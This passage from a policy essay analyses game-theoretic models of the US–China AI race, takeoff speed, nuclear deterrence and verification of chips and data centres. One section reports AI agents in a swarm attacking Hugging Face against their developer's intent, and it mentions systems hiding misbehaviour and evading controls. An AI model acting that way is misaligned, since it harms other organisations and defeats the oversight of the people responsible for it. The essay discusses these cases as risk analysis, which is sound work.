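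Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes the race is already under way and reaches a much bleaker result. Two states decide when to deploy AGI. More time for safety research makes a successful deployment more likely, but the first state to deploy takes most or all of the prize. If the system is misaligned, both states suffer the same loss. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same whether a state goes first or second, so it doesn't affect that choice.

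Suppose deployment costs 0.1, has an 80% chance of being safe and leaves nothing for the second state, and a catastrophe is a loss of 5 for each state. In Tan's formulas, a state deploys once AGI is worth 0.125, although deploying has a negative expected payoff until AGI is worth 1.375. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10 instead, the upper value rises to 2.625 and the lower one does not move, so the range in which states race irrationally widens but the race is still just as likely.

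In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. The worse the retaliation would be, the more that state gains by waiting. In the AI race, waiting doesn't protect a state if its rival builds a misaligned system.

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same chance of disaster. It describes well what happens to *M* when China is greedy and equally careful. It leaves out the possibility that American restraint would persuade a security-seeking China to wait, which is how catastrophe enters *F*. Tan draws a similar distinction between his model and the RAND one, which he describes as a choice made before the race begins. So the two models can have the same payoffs and still imply different policies, if only one assumes that the rival can still be persuaded to wait.

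One of Tan's remedies is to share the benefits. If the second state received half of them, neither state would gain anything by deploying first. Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint laboratory would do something similar between countries. Tan also proposes making a developer liable for catastrophe, but legal penalties work less well against governments than against companies, and they would not work at all if humanity went extinct.

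### The temptation to save the world first

Tan's model becomes more unstable if each state thinks its own AI would be safer. Suppose the United States believes its own deployment has an 80% chance of success and China's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 5, going first appears to reduce the expected loss by 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 cost of deployment. The United States would therefore go first even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most frightened of misalignment may have the strongest motive to race.

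This is the same belief that kept the threshold above 0.56 in the last row of the table. People can easily hold it sincerely and be wrong. Tan points out that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified being at the front of AI development by their concern about what others would build. At most one of them can run the safest company. If Chinese leaders think the same way about American developers, both countries will race for the sake of safety, and at least one will be mistaken about which system is safer.

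The saviour premium still matters when the difference in safety is real. If a rival really were reckless and certain to continue, leaving it to race alone would be dangerous for everyone. But it would be a mistake to consider the rival's recklessness and ignore the race's effect on one's own standards.

### When competition lowers the winner's standards

The oldest of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), is about that loss of standards. Teams differ in skill and choose how many precautions to take. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its precautions determine the chance of avoiding disaster. The teams also have a degree of enmity, from 0, where a team is content for another to win, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

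The model's results depend on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Suppose the highest possible skill gives a team as much advantage as abandoning every precaution. If two teams have maximum enmity and know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero, because winning is no longer worth the added risk.

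Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' skill can raise the chance of disaster. Consider two teams with maximum enmity, where the importance of skill is doubled so that the best team's advantage is twice what anyone could gain by cutting corners. The chance of disaster is then zero if nobody knows any team's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' skill. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

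*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model in which learning that a rival is close encourages both sides to cut corners, while learning that it is far away can make them more cautious. American intelligence about China's progress could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close China turns out to be.

Armstrong and colleagues treat catastrophe as worse than defeat except at maximum enmity (*C* = 1 in the worked example), where the two are equally bad. Teams with maximum enmity are more willing to gamble than people who think extinction would be much worse than coming second. But some officials may share these teams' preferences, as do Katzke and Futerman's hypothetical officials, who see Chinese domination as no better than loss of control.

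*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of them ahead, that each choose between racing and pausing. In the model, catastrophe can be far worse than defeat, even when the winner takes everything. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. A larger lead improves the odds of winning and racing improves them further, but both help less when there is more uncertainty about how to build superintelligence.

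The paper describes four possible worlds:

- Preemption, where both states race.
- Safe Harmony, where both pause.
- Trust, where either a mutual race or a mutual pause is stable.
- Subversion, where the leader pauses and the state behind races.

They apply these labels to different combinations of the lead, the value of winning and the harm from catastrophe. On their scale, a safe victory is worth 1 and, when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. In their case of well-informed enemies, if the leader has a 70% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, their formulas put both states in Preemption unless catastrophe is worse than about −2.6. Between −2.6 and −4.9, both are in Trust. If catastrophe is worse than −4.9, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival would pause too. In the worked example's units, −4.9 is a *C* of about 5.9, close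 to the 6.6 at which restraint became better toward either type.

Subversion appears if the leader is further ahead. With an 88% chance of winning, the leader would pause on its own once catastrophe was worse than −1.4, but its rival would keep racing until catastrophe was worse than −3.6. A confident leader can be careful, while the state behind can realistically catch up only by cutting corners. If the United States is the leader, a bigger lead could make its restraint easier and China's less likely.

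Restraint does well in this model partly because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. If the United States pauses while China races, the chance of catastrophe is 15% multiplied by China's chance of being first, which is less than the 15% risk when both race. In the model, American racing therefore always adds to the danger. The paper calls pausing a moratorium, but its payoffs assume that someone still builds superintelligence and gets the prize. A treaty that stopped everyone from building it would remove that prize, and an American pause that really stopped the work would leave China to build it alone. The model is therefore better evidence for slow, careful development than for a ban.

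Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Both facts are reasons to look closely at the 15% figure, though neither affects the algebra.

### Who moves the frontier

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends on the most capable AI system in existence, whoever owns it. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than full-speed development. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

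They find three ranges of risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on the companies' expectations. When the risk is high, restraint is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. In one of their examples, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the risk of disaster is constant, the boundaries between the ranges are 0.5 and 1 per abstract unit of time, which does not correspond to a year.

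The upper boundary exists because a leader can reduce the danger by itself. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the frontier stops being dangerous until the other company overtakes the leader. When the risk is high enough, this safe period is worth losing part of the lead, even if the rival never slows down. A company that is behind can't reduce the danger this way, because stopping its own work leaves the frontier where it was.

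While the United States leads, slowing down can lower the worldwide risk until China catches up, even if China is greedy. After that, the United States has lost its lead. The benefit lasts longer if China depends on American models to advance, as ChinaTalk argued. It could be worthwhile if researchers used the time well, but it would not prevent a later catastrophe by itself.

Fudenberg and Koh also give a strategic reason to invest in safety research. If safety advances at 90% of full speed instead of 50%, the two boundaries in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A company that stays within the limits of safety can then grow almost as fast as one that ignores them, so it has less to gain from racing. This runs counter to the concern that a partial remedy would lead the trailing state to hurry, but both effects could be real. A remedy that lets developers advance safely reduces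 the gain from racing, whereas one that only makes a reckless system seem less frightening could encourage them to race.

Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China. A company that falls behind loses profits but is not conquered, so a state that fears permanent defeat has more reason to race. But the companies in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about the harm to society. A government that valued its citizens' lives would have that additional reason to slow down. The model does not show which difference matters more.

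Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that rivalry can be very hard to escape even under more realistic assumptions. It begins with a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI, but only on nonproliferation. That would keep others from getting the technology but could still leave both governments racing to build it.

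### The size of the risk and the part racing adds

Nobody has measured *q*₀, *q*₁ or *q*₂. Roussel and colleagues use surveys to justify 15% as a reasonable figure for the chance of catastrophe, but they warn that such forecasts are very uncertain. Among more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more, and median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. An earlier survey found a combined probability of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes.

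These opinions are about the future of advanced AI in general, not how much safer a government would be under restraint. In the model, the whole 15% comes from racing, because a winner that paused has no risk. A researcher who gives a 15% chance of catastrophe may think that careful development would lower it to 2%, or only to 12%. The case for restraint would be much weaker at 12%.

Evidence that AI is dangerous changes the policy much more if it also shows that hurrying increases the danger. In the worked example, adding ten percentage points to each of the original three risks makes them 12%, 20% and 30%. The threshold then falls only from 0.57 to 0.56 when *C* is 1, and from 0.12 to about 0.08 when *C* is 5. Doubling the original risks instead, to 4%, 20% and 40%, lowers the threshold to 0.44 when *C* is 1, and restraint is better toward either type once *C* exceeds 3.1. Halving the original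 risks raises the threshold to 0.64 when *C* is 1 and 0.37 when *C* is 5.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that current systems can be misaligned, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. The attack harmed another company, and it gives people who thought such behaviour was only hypothetical a reason to take it more seriously.

The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. A swarm's attack on computers does not show that people cannot stop the swarm, or that misbehaviour would grow into permanent loss of control as systems improved. One attack also cannot show how often similar systems misbehave. Amodei's warning about a more capable swarm was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist. Developers may fix this problem, or they may train systems that hide it better.

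The attack also gives no direct comparison between the United States and China, or between racing and restraint. An American company built the swarm, so officials should be less confident that American developers are three times as safe. But a similar company might have built the same system at a slower pace, and Chinese companies might have had worse incidents that nobody has disclosed. The attack gives officials a reason to raise their estimates of all three risks, but it doesn't show how much the risks differ.

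A little evidence suggests that competition affects safety work. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, after both of its leaders resigned. Tan cites this as a sign that companies are giving up safety for speed. It may well be, but OpenAI had American competitors too, so it is hard to know how much of the pressure came from China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their argument rests centrally on the assumption that racing increases risk, and they cite earlier work to support it. The assumption is plausible, since hurried developers have less time for tests, but nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is.

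*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that a test explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated the risk before the test and found it small. AI developers have no comparable calculation for a future superintelligence. They can study current models, but they have to judge how much they can learn from those models about later ones.

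Even if Washington and Beijing both held back, *q*₀ would not be zero. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably far from the frontier, but a long American and Chinese pause would give others time to catch up, and the difference between *q*₂ and *q*₀ would shrink if some were careless. A pause that covered only two countries would therefore add less safety each year, unless those countries used the time to improve safety or bring the others into the pause.

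Governments act on the risks they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing the scientists' statements of 2023 and the international summits and new government safety institutes that followed. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech.

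The person making the decision does not always share experts' concern. Trump has called fear of AI a hoax. A president who believes that would put all three risks near zero, which returns the threshold to its original 0.70. If he also thinks the prize for winning is even 50 percent larger than the original, no evidence of Chinese moderation would persuade him to hold back. Rendall and colleagues also worry about officials who take the danger seriously but accept a double-digit chance of losing control because falling behind seems worse. Evidence about misalignment could change the president's mind, but the officials would also need a reason to believe that racing itself adds to the risk.

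## How the speed of AI progress changes the two costs

Officials who compare the danger of racing with the danger of losing also have to guess how long takeoff, the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, would last. If it took a decade, a government that had misread its rival could notice and change course. If it took a few months, the government might be stuck with whatever policy it had when takeoff began. People who want to race and people who want restraint both cite a fast takeoff as support, because it would make both mistakes more harmful.

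### What a fast takeoff would do

A fast takeoff would enlarge the winner's advantage. Suppose China is six months behind the United States. At today's pace, models released six months apart can do mostly the same things. If American progress became ten times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power between countries. A miss would then cost more, because a greedy China that won could do more harm.

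Speed would also leave less time for safety work during a race, which would make a false alarm costlier. Ord thinks AI would probably speed up the development of dangerous capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from systems that are capable enough to misbehave but too weak to cause a catastrophe. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators had weeks to work out what OpenAI's agents had done. In a fast takeoff, a much stronger model could arrive before a similar investigation was finished.

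AI might speed up safety research too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that defenders against cyberattacks could keep pace with attackers, since both work in software. They are less hopeful about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to make a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Alignment probably falls in between, because AI systems can run experiments quickly but people still have to decide whether to trust those systems, which may be misaligned.

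A fast takeoff would also give governments fewer chances to test each other and correct a mistake. Jervis recommended breaking one large bargain into many small ones. Suppose the United States holds back in ten steps, each of which risks a tenth of the loss from a miss, and discovers after the first step that China is cheating. In the original worked example, the loss is then 0.07 instead of 0.7, and the trust threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.19. If takeoff leaves time for only one step, the threshold stays at 0.70.

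A slow takeoff would also make false alarms easier to correct. If the United States could end a mistaken race as early as it could end mistaken restraint, both costs would shrink to a tenth and the threshold would stay at 0.70. But the United States can end its own restraint alone, while it needs China's cooperation to end a race. A fast takeoff, which removes the time for correction, therefore probably adds more to the cost of a miss than to the cost of a false alarm.

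Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks speed could make relations more stable. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that the most dangerous period is the approach to AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Her argument depends on transparency as well as speed, and the race may not be transparent. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use their newest systems internally, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Beijing would then know least about American capabilities when they were changing fastest.

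### Weighing the prize against the danger

The extended formulas can show the opposing effects of the larger prize and the lost safety time. The larger prize raises *D*, the American loss if China wins safely, while the lost time raises the chance of catastrophe. The table starts from the earlier catastrophe risks of 2% under mutual restraint, 10% if China races alone and 20% if both race. The United States still has a 70% chance of winning a race that ends safely, and *C*, the loss from a catastrophe, stays at 5.

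| Assumption | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of a miss (*M*) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, *D* = 1 | 1.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| *D* rises to 2 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| *D* = 2, and the risk when both race rises to 35% | 2.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| The same, and the risk when China races alone rises to 25% | 2.04 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

With the original values, an official who thinks there is a 30% chance that China is a security seeker should favour restraint. If faster progress only doubles the harm of a Chinese victory, the official should favour racing, but if it also makes a mutual race much more dangerous, restraint is better again. With *D* at 2, the two effects cancel when the risk of a mutual race reaches about 32%. If that risk is above about 39%, restraint is better even if China is certain to be greedy.

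A fast takeoff would probably make a lone Chinese project more dangerous too, as the last row assumes. American restraint cannot remove that danger if China is greedy, so the threshold falls to 0.23 rather than 0.07. Speed might also help whoever is ahead, since the follower would have less time to catch up. If the American chance of winning rises from 70% to 90%, the thresholds in the last three rows become 0.52, 0.19 and 0.33.

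Aschenbrenner's forecast of a fast takeoff is therefore not enough to justify racing. He would also have to show that a fast takeoff increases the value of winning more than racing during it increases the danger.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The main route to a fast takeoff is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. AI companies have published figures suggesting that one has begun. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) notes that its own models made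 the ratings behind the second figure. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while its researchers still spent most of their time choosing what to try and waiting for results. Evidence about AI's judgement is more informative. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

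Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more researchers or computing power. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Past data suggest that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 1% more effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient. The feedback is then strong enough if those 0.065 points add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

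Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear gain for engineers who used AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an exaggeration, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but that the return from each point is rising.

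The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that 1% more effort raises efficiency by 1.2% to 1.9% in three areas of AI research. Using those values in the same calculation lowers the required return to between 8% and 13% per point, so 9% could be enough. The staff survey probably biases the 9% upward, while averaging over 16 points probably makes it too low for the newest models.

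Chan and colleagues worry more about what happens after AI fully automates its own research. On the same estimates, and with no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The company researchers can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but their employers benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

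The paper describes several possible bottlenecks: new ideas may get harder to find, some research tasks may resist automation, and training a leading model can take three months or more. The evidence is mixed on whether computing power is another. If experiments must grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause explosive progress. But researchers may be able to learn what they need from small experiments, as they sometimes do now.

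Ord gives a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts, in which AI capability grows without limit in a finite time. He looks at how long each AI system takes to help build a better one. If every such round takes three months, there are only four in a year, and each adds a finite amount. Unlimited growth would require the rounds to keep shrinking towards zero, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit in a finite time. Ord expects them to reach a minimum length instead. Progress would accelerate for a while, continue at a fast but steady rate of growth, and eventually level off.

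Ord's argument bears on models such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In that simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, meaning unlimited growth in finite time, within six years. His objection rules out much less than it seems to, because a dangerous takeoff doesn't require a singularity. He points out that doing everything ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into one year. He also warns that measurements near the borderline cannot reliably predict what will happen, since small errors change the forecast completely. This warning applies to the 9% and 15% figures.

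Forecasters disagree about the timing. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Those forecasts predate most of the company figures. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

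An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could advance very quickly at work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at other work. Hacking and evading controls depend heavily on programming skill, while most military power also depends on factories, testing and trained people. A narrow acceleration could therefore increase the danger of losing control well before it doubled the value of winning, which would lower the trust threshold. The main exception is cyberwarfare, where software skill is itself a military advantage.

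Taken together, the evidence makes a large acceleration in the next few years plausible enough to plan for, but it is much weaker on whether takeoff would last months or years.

### How long the American lead is

Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow here depends on how long it takes compared with China's lag behind the United States in AI. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimate is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months.

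The four-month figure could be wrong in either direction. Some open models are not Chinese, and Chinese companies may keep their best models closed. American companies also use systems internally before releasing them, so their real lead may be longer than published models suggest. A Chinese model trained on the outputs of an American one may match its test scores but not its ability to do new research, the ability that matters most in a takeoff.

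The table shows how far China would have got by the time the United States reached superintelligence, assuming that China follows the same path at the same speed but starts later.

| Length of takeoff | China four months behind | China nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Takeoff not yet begun | Takeoff not yet begun |
| 1 year | 8 months into takeoff | 3 months into takeoff |
| 3 years | 32 months into takeoff | 27 months into takeoff |

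If takeoff lasts three months, even the shorter lead is enough for the United States to finish before China starts. If it lasts three years, China is close behind throughout, and neither government can count on a monopoly. A one-year takeoff is harder to judge. If China were four months behind, it would be two-thirds of the way through its own takeoff when the United States finished, but it could still be far behind in capability if most of the progress came near the end.

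If the United States really has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, it could run many more automated researchers, which could widen the gap in AI capabilities between the two countries. But China could close that gap very quickly by stealing a model, since it would then have the model's capabilities.

A four-month lead allows a safety pause of about four months, however long takeoff lasts. In a three-month takeoff, that pause would extend the time available from three months to seven. This scenario is the most favourable one for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use it for such a pause. But alignment researchers might need years, and the government would have to recognise the danger and order the pause within weeks.

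### Whether the winner could overcome nuclear deterrence

A lead in AI does not automatically give a country power over others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which favours an international halt, lists turning a lead into a decisive advantage as a separate problem for any American project, along with keeping the lead and avoiding misalignment. Gaining a decisive advantage may be very hard against a country with nuclear weapons.

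The political scientist James Fearon argues, in the same volume as Kreps's chapter, that economic growth from AI would not change the protection nuclear weapons give weaker states. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. They make North Korea fairly safe from invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and a small population compared with the United States. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

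To escape this, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy its enemy's weapons before they could be used, or block nearly all of them after launch. Fearon doubts it could do either. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could also add decoys and move its forces at random, and even a superintelligence cannot predict random moves chosen in secret.

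A perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into enemy cities or send them by underwater drone. Fearon says AI might overcome these obstacles if it could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons. He has no answer to that possibility, but he doesn't think policy can usefully plan for every imaginable AI power.

If Fearon is right, the cost of a miss is much lower than people who want to race assume. Suppose deterrence cuts *D* to 0.5 instead of speed doubling it. With the original risks and *C* still at 5, *M* is −0.17, so restraint is better whichever type China is. Deterrence would also protect China if the United States won the race, so Beijing would have less reason to attack American data centres.

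Aschenbrenner disagrees because he expects better sensors to find the submarines. Chan and colleagues also think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. Fearon concedes that a country able to fix all its own software flaws while disabling its enemy's command systems could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So *D* could still be large for the United States and its partners even if nobody could invade America.

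Faster AI progress somewhat strengthens Aschenbrenner's argument. Many of Fearon's countermeasures, such as spreading out weapons and disconnecting command systems from computer networks, take time, and he accepts that delays could matter. But the attacker would also need time to build the sensors and interceptors its AI had designed, and factories will probably speed up less than software does. That makes a sudden cyber advantage more believable than a sudden ability to destroy every Chinese or American warhead.

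Leaders may act on their fears even if Fearon is right. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and Miles Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. A faster takeoff would give Beijing less time to check whether that fear was justified. The danger of a needless war therefore adds to the cost of a false alarm, even if the winner's advantage turns out to be modest.

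Fearon takes no position on AI systems that act on their own aims. Deterrence works by threatening what an enemy values, and a misaligned system has no cities to threaten. Nuclear weapons may therefore reduce what the United States would lose to a victorious China, but not what both countries would lose to a system neither controlled.

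## How far verification can make restraint safe

Verification could expose Chinese cheating on an agreement while the United States still had time to respond. If China cheated and still won the race, nuclear deterrence would limit what the United States lost. Washington might still be wrong about China's aims, but the mistake would do less harm.

The earlier example in which catastrophe is as bad as Chinese domination (*C* = 1) shows how much this could matter. With the original risks of 2%, 10% and 20%, a false alarm costs 0.42, a miss costs 0.56 and the trust threshold is 0.57. Suppose monitoring has a 70% chance of catching a Chinese violation in time, and a violation caught in time costs the United States only 0.1. The expected cost of a miss is then

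0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.238,

and the threshold falls to 0.238/(0.238 + 0.42) = 0.36. A government that is 45% confident that China is a security seeker should race without this monitoring and hold back with it. Even monitoring that catches only half of violations lowers the threshold to 0.44.

The calculation assumes that a greedy China always cheats. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that verification also deters violations, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to try. A greedy China that complies gives the United States the same benefit as a peaceful one. In the example, restraint is better if there is more than a 36% chance that a greedy China would comply, even if Washington is certain that China is greedy.

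Verification also lets a state prove its own good behaviour. In the earlier example based on Kydd's work, a security-seeking China had a 75% chance of trusting the United States enough to hold back. If inspections of American data centres raised that to 95%, the overall probability that China would reciprocate American restraint would rise from 60% to 76%. But the United States would have to open its industry to inspections that Beijing trusted.

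### Whether detection comes in time

Catching a violation helps only if detection and response together take less time than the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. Nuclear inspectors work with a similar interval called breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to build a bomb. Harack and colleagues note that breakout time affects how often inspectors have to check.

Suppose a secret Chinese project would take twelve months to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors visit every three months, officials take up to two months to confirm a violation, and American companies need four months to get back to full speed. The United States would then have at least three months to spare. If AI research went twice as fast, the Chinese project would need only six months, and the same monitoring could leave too little time to respond. Faster AI might shorten the American response too, but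 it would do less to speed up inspections and political decisions.

To respond quickly, the United States would have to keep data centres and research teams ready to restart. China would probably do the same, and each government could mistake the other's preparations for a plan to break the agreement. Nobody can yet quantify the timing condition. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability.

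The equipment also has to be in place before anyone needs it. Harack and colleagues think serious work would have to start at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full-scale checks on AI development could begin. If the fastest forecasts of takeoff are right, governments that wait for clear evidence of danger will start too late.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but computing power requires chips, which are physical objects and limited in number. The more of the world's chips that inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be.

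Under the approach in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that declared models were made as claimed, that those models meet the agreed rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the check that was easiest to evade, so doing three well would not make up for neglecting the fourth.

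Chip production is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could count advanced chips at the factories that make them and track them to the data centres that use them, which requires record-keeping and access more than new technology. A secret factory could make the count too low, but Harack and colleagues point out that money and skilled workers committed to known production are unavailable for a secret plant, which helps outsiders estimate how large one could be.

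Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources, and governments presumably know more. If an agreement controlled every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only at the start.

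Counting a country's chips reveals the size of its AI industry, but the chips' locations are more sensitive. Armed forces that depend on AI will not want to reveal those locations to a rival, who could then target them. The locations would also help a government planning the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose as a deterrent. Harack and colleagues suggest specialised hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips without learning exactly where they are.

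Large data centres are also fairly easy to find. Analysts can use satellite images, building permits and company documents, looking especially for the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that intelligence services could find the largest sites within days or weeks. According to the paper, sites with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether anyone could reliably find sites with 1,000.

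Searching from outside needs no permission and exposes few secrets that aren't already in view. The naval treaties of the 1920s also worked without inspectors, because governments thought nobody could hide a fleet under construction. Barnett and Scher think visibility into rival AI projects is probably high today because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are similarly hard to hide.

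That could change if developers learn to spread training over many small sites without losing much efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume they will, to test whether verification would still work. Inspectors could then no longer rely on finding a few enormous buildings and would have to account for much smaller groups of chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Finding a data centre shows roughly how much computing it can do, but not whether its owner is training a larger model than an agreement allows. To check this, inspectors could ask the owner to declare every large job. They could then compare the declared total with an estimate from power meters and other sensors, and repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared training to confirm that it happened. If the declared jobs were genuine and used all the available capacity, there would be no room for a large secret run.

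Baker and colleagues think inspectors could add such sensors to existing data centres, but list unsolved technical problems, and someone would also have to manufacture and install the sensors. Power readings reveal fairly little about a company's work, but repeating part of a training run requires the company's code and data. Inspectors would therefore need a separate computer system that both countries trusted not to leak them.

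Rules about the purpose of a computation are harder to check than rules about its size. A government might promise not to train a model on certain data, for example, or not to release one before testing it. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check this without handing the model to a rival:

1. As a data centre works, its equipment produces *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that fix what the data and software were without revealing them.
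2. The owner later sends the real data and software to a neutral data centre that both countries have helped to build and secure.
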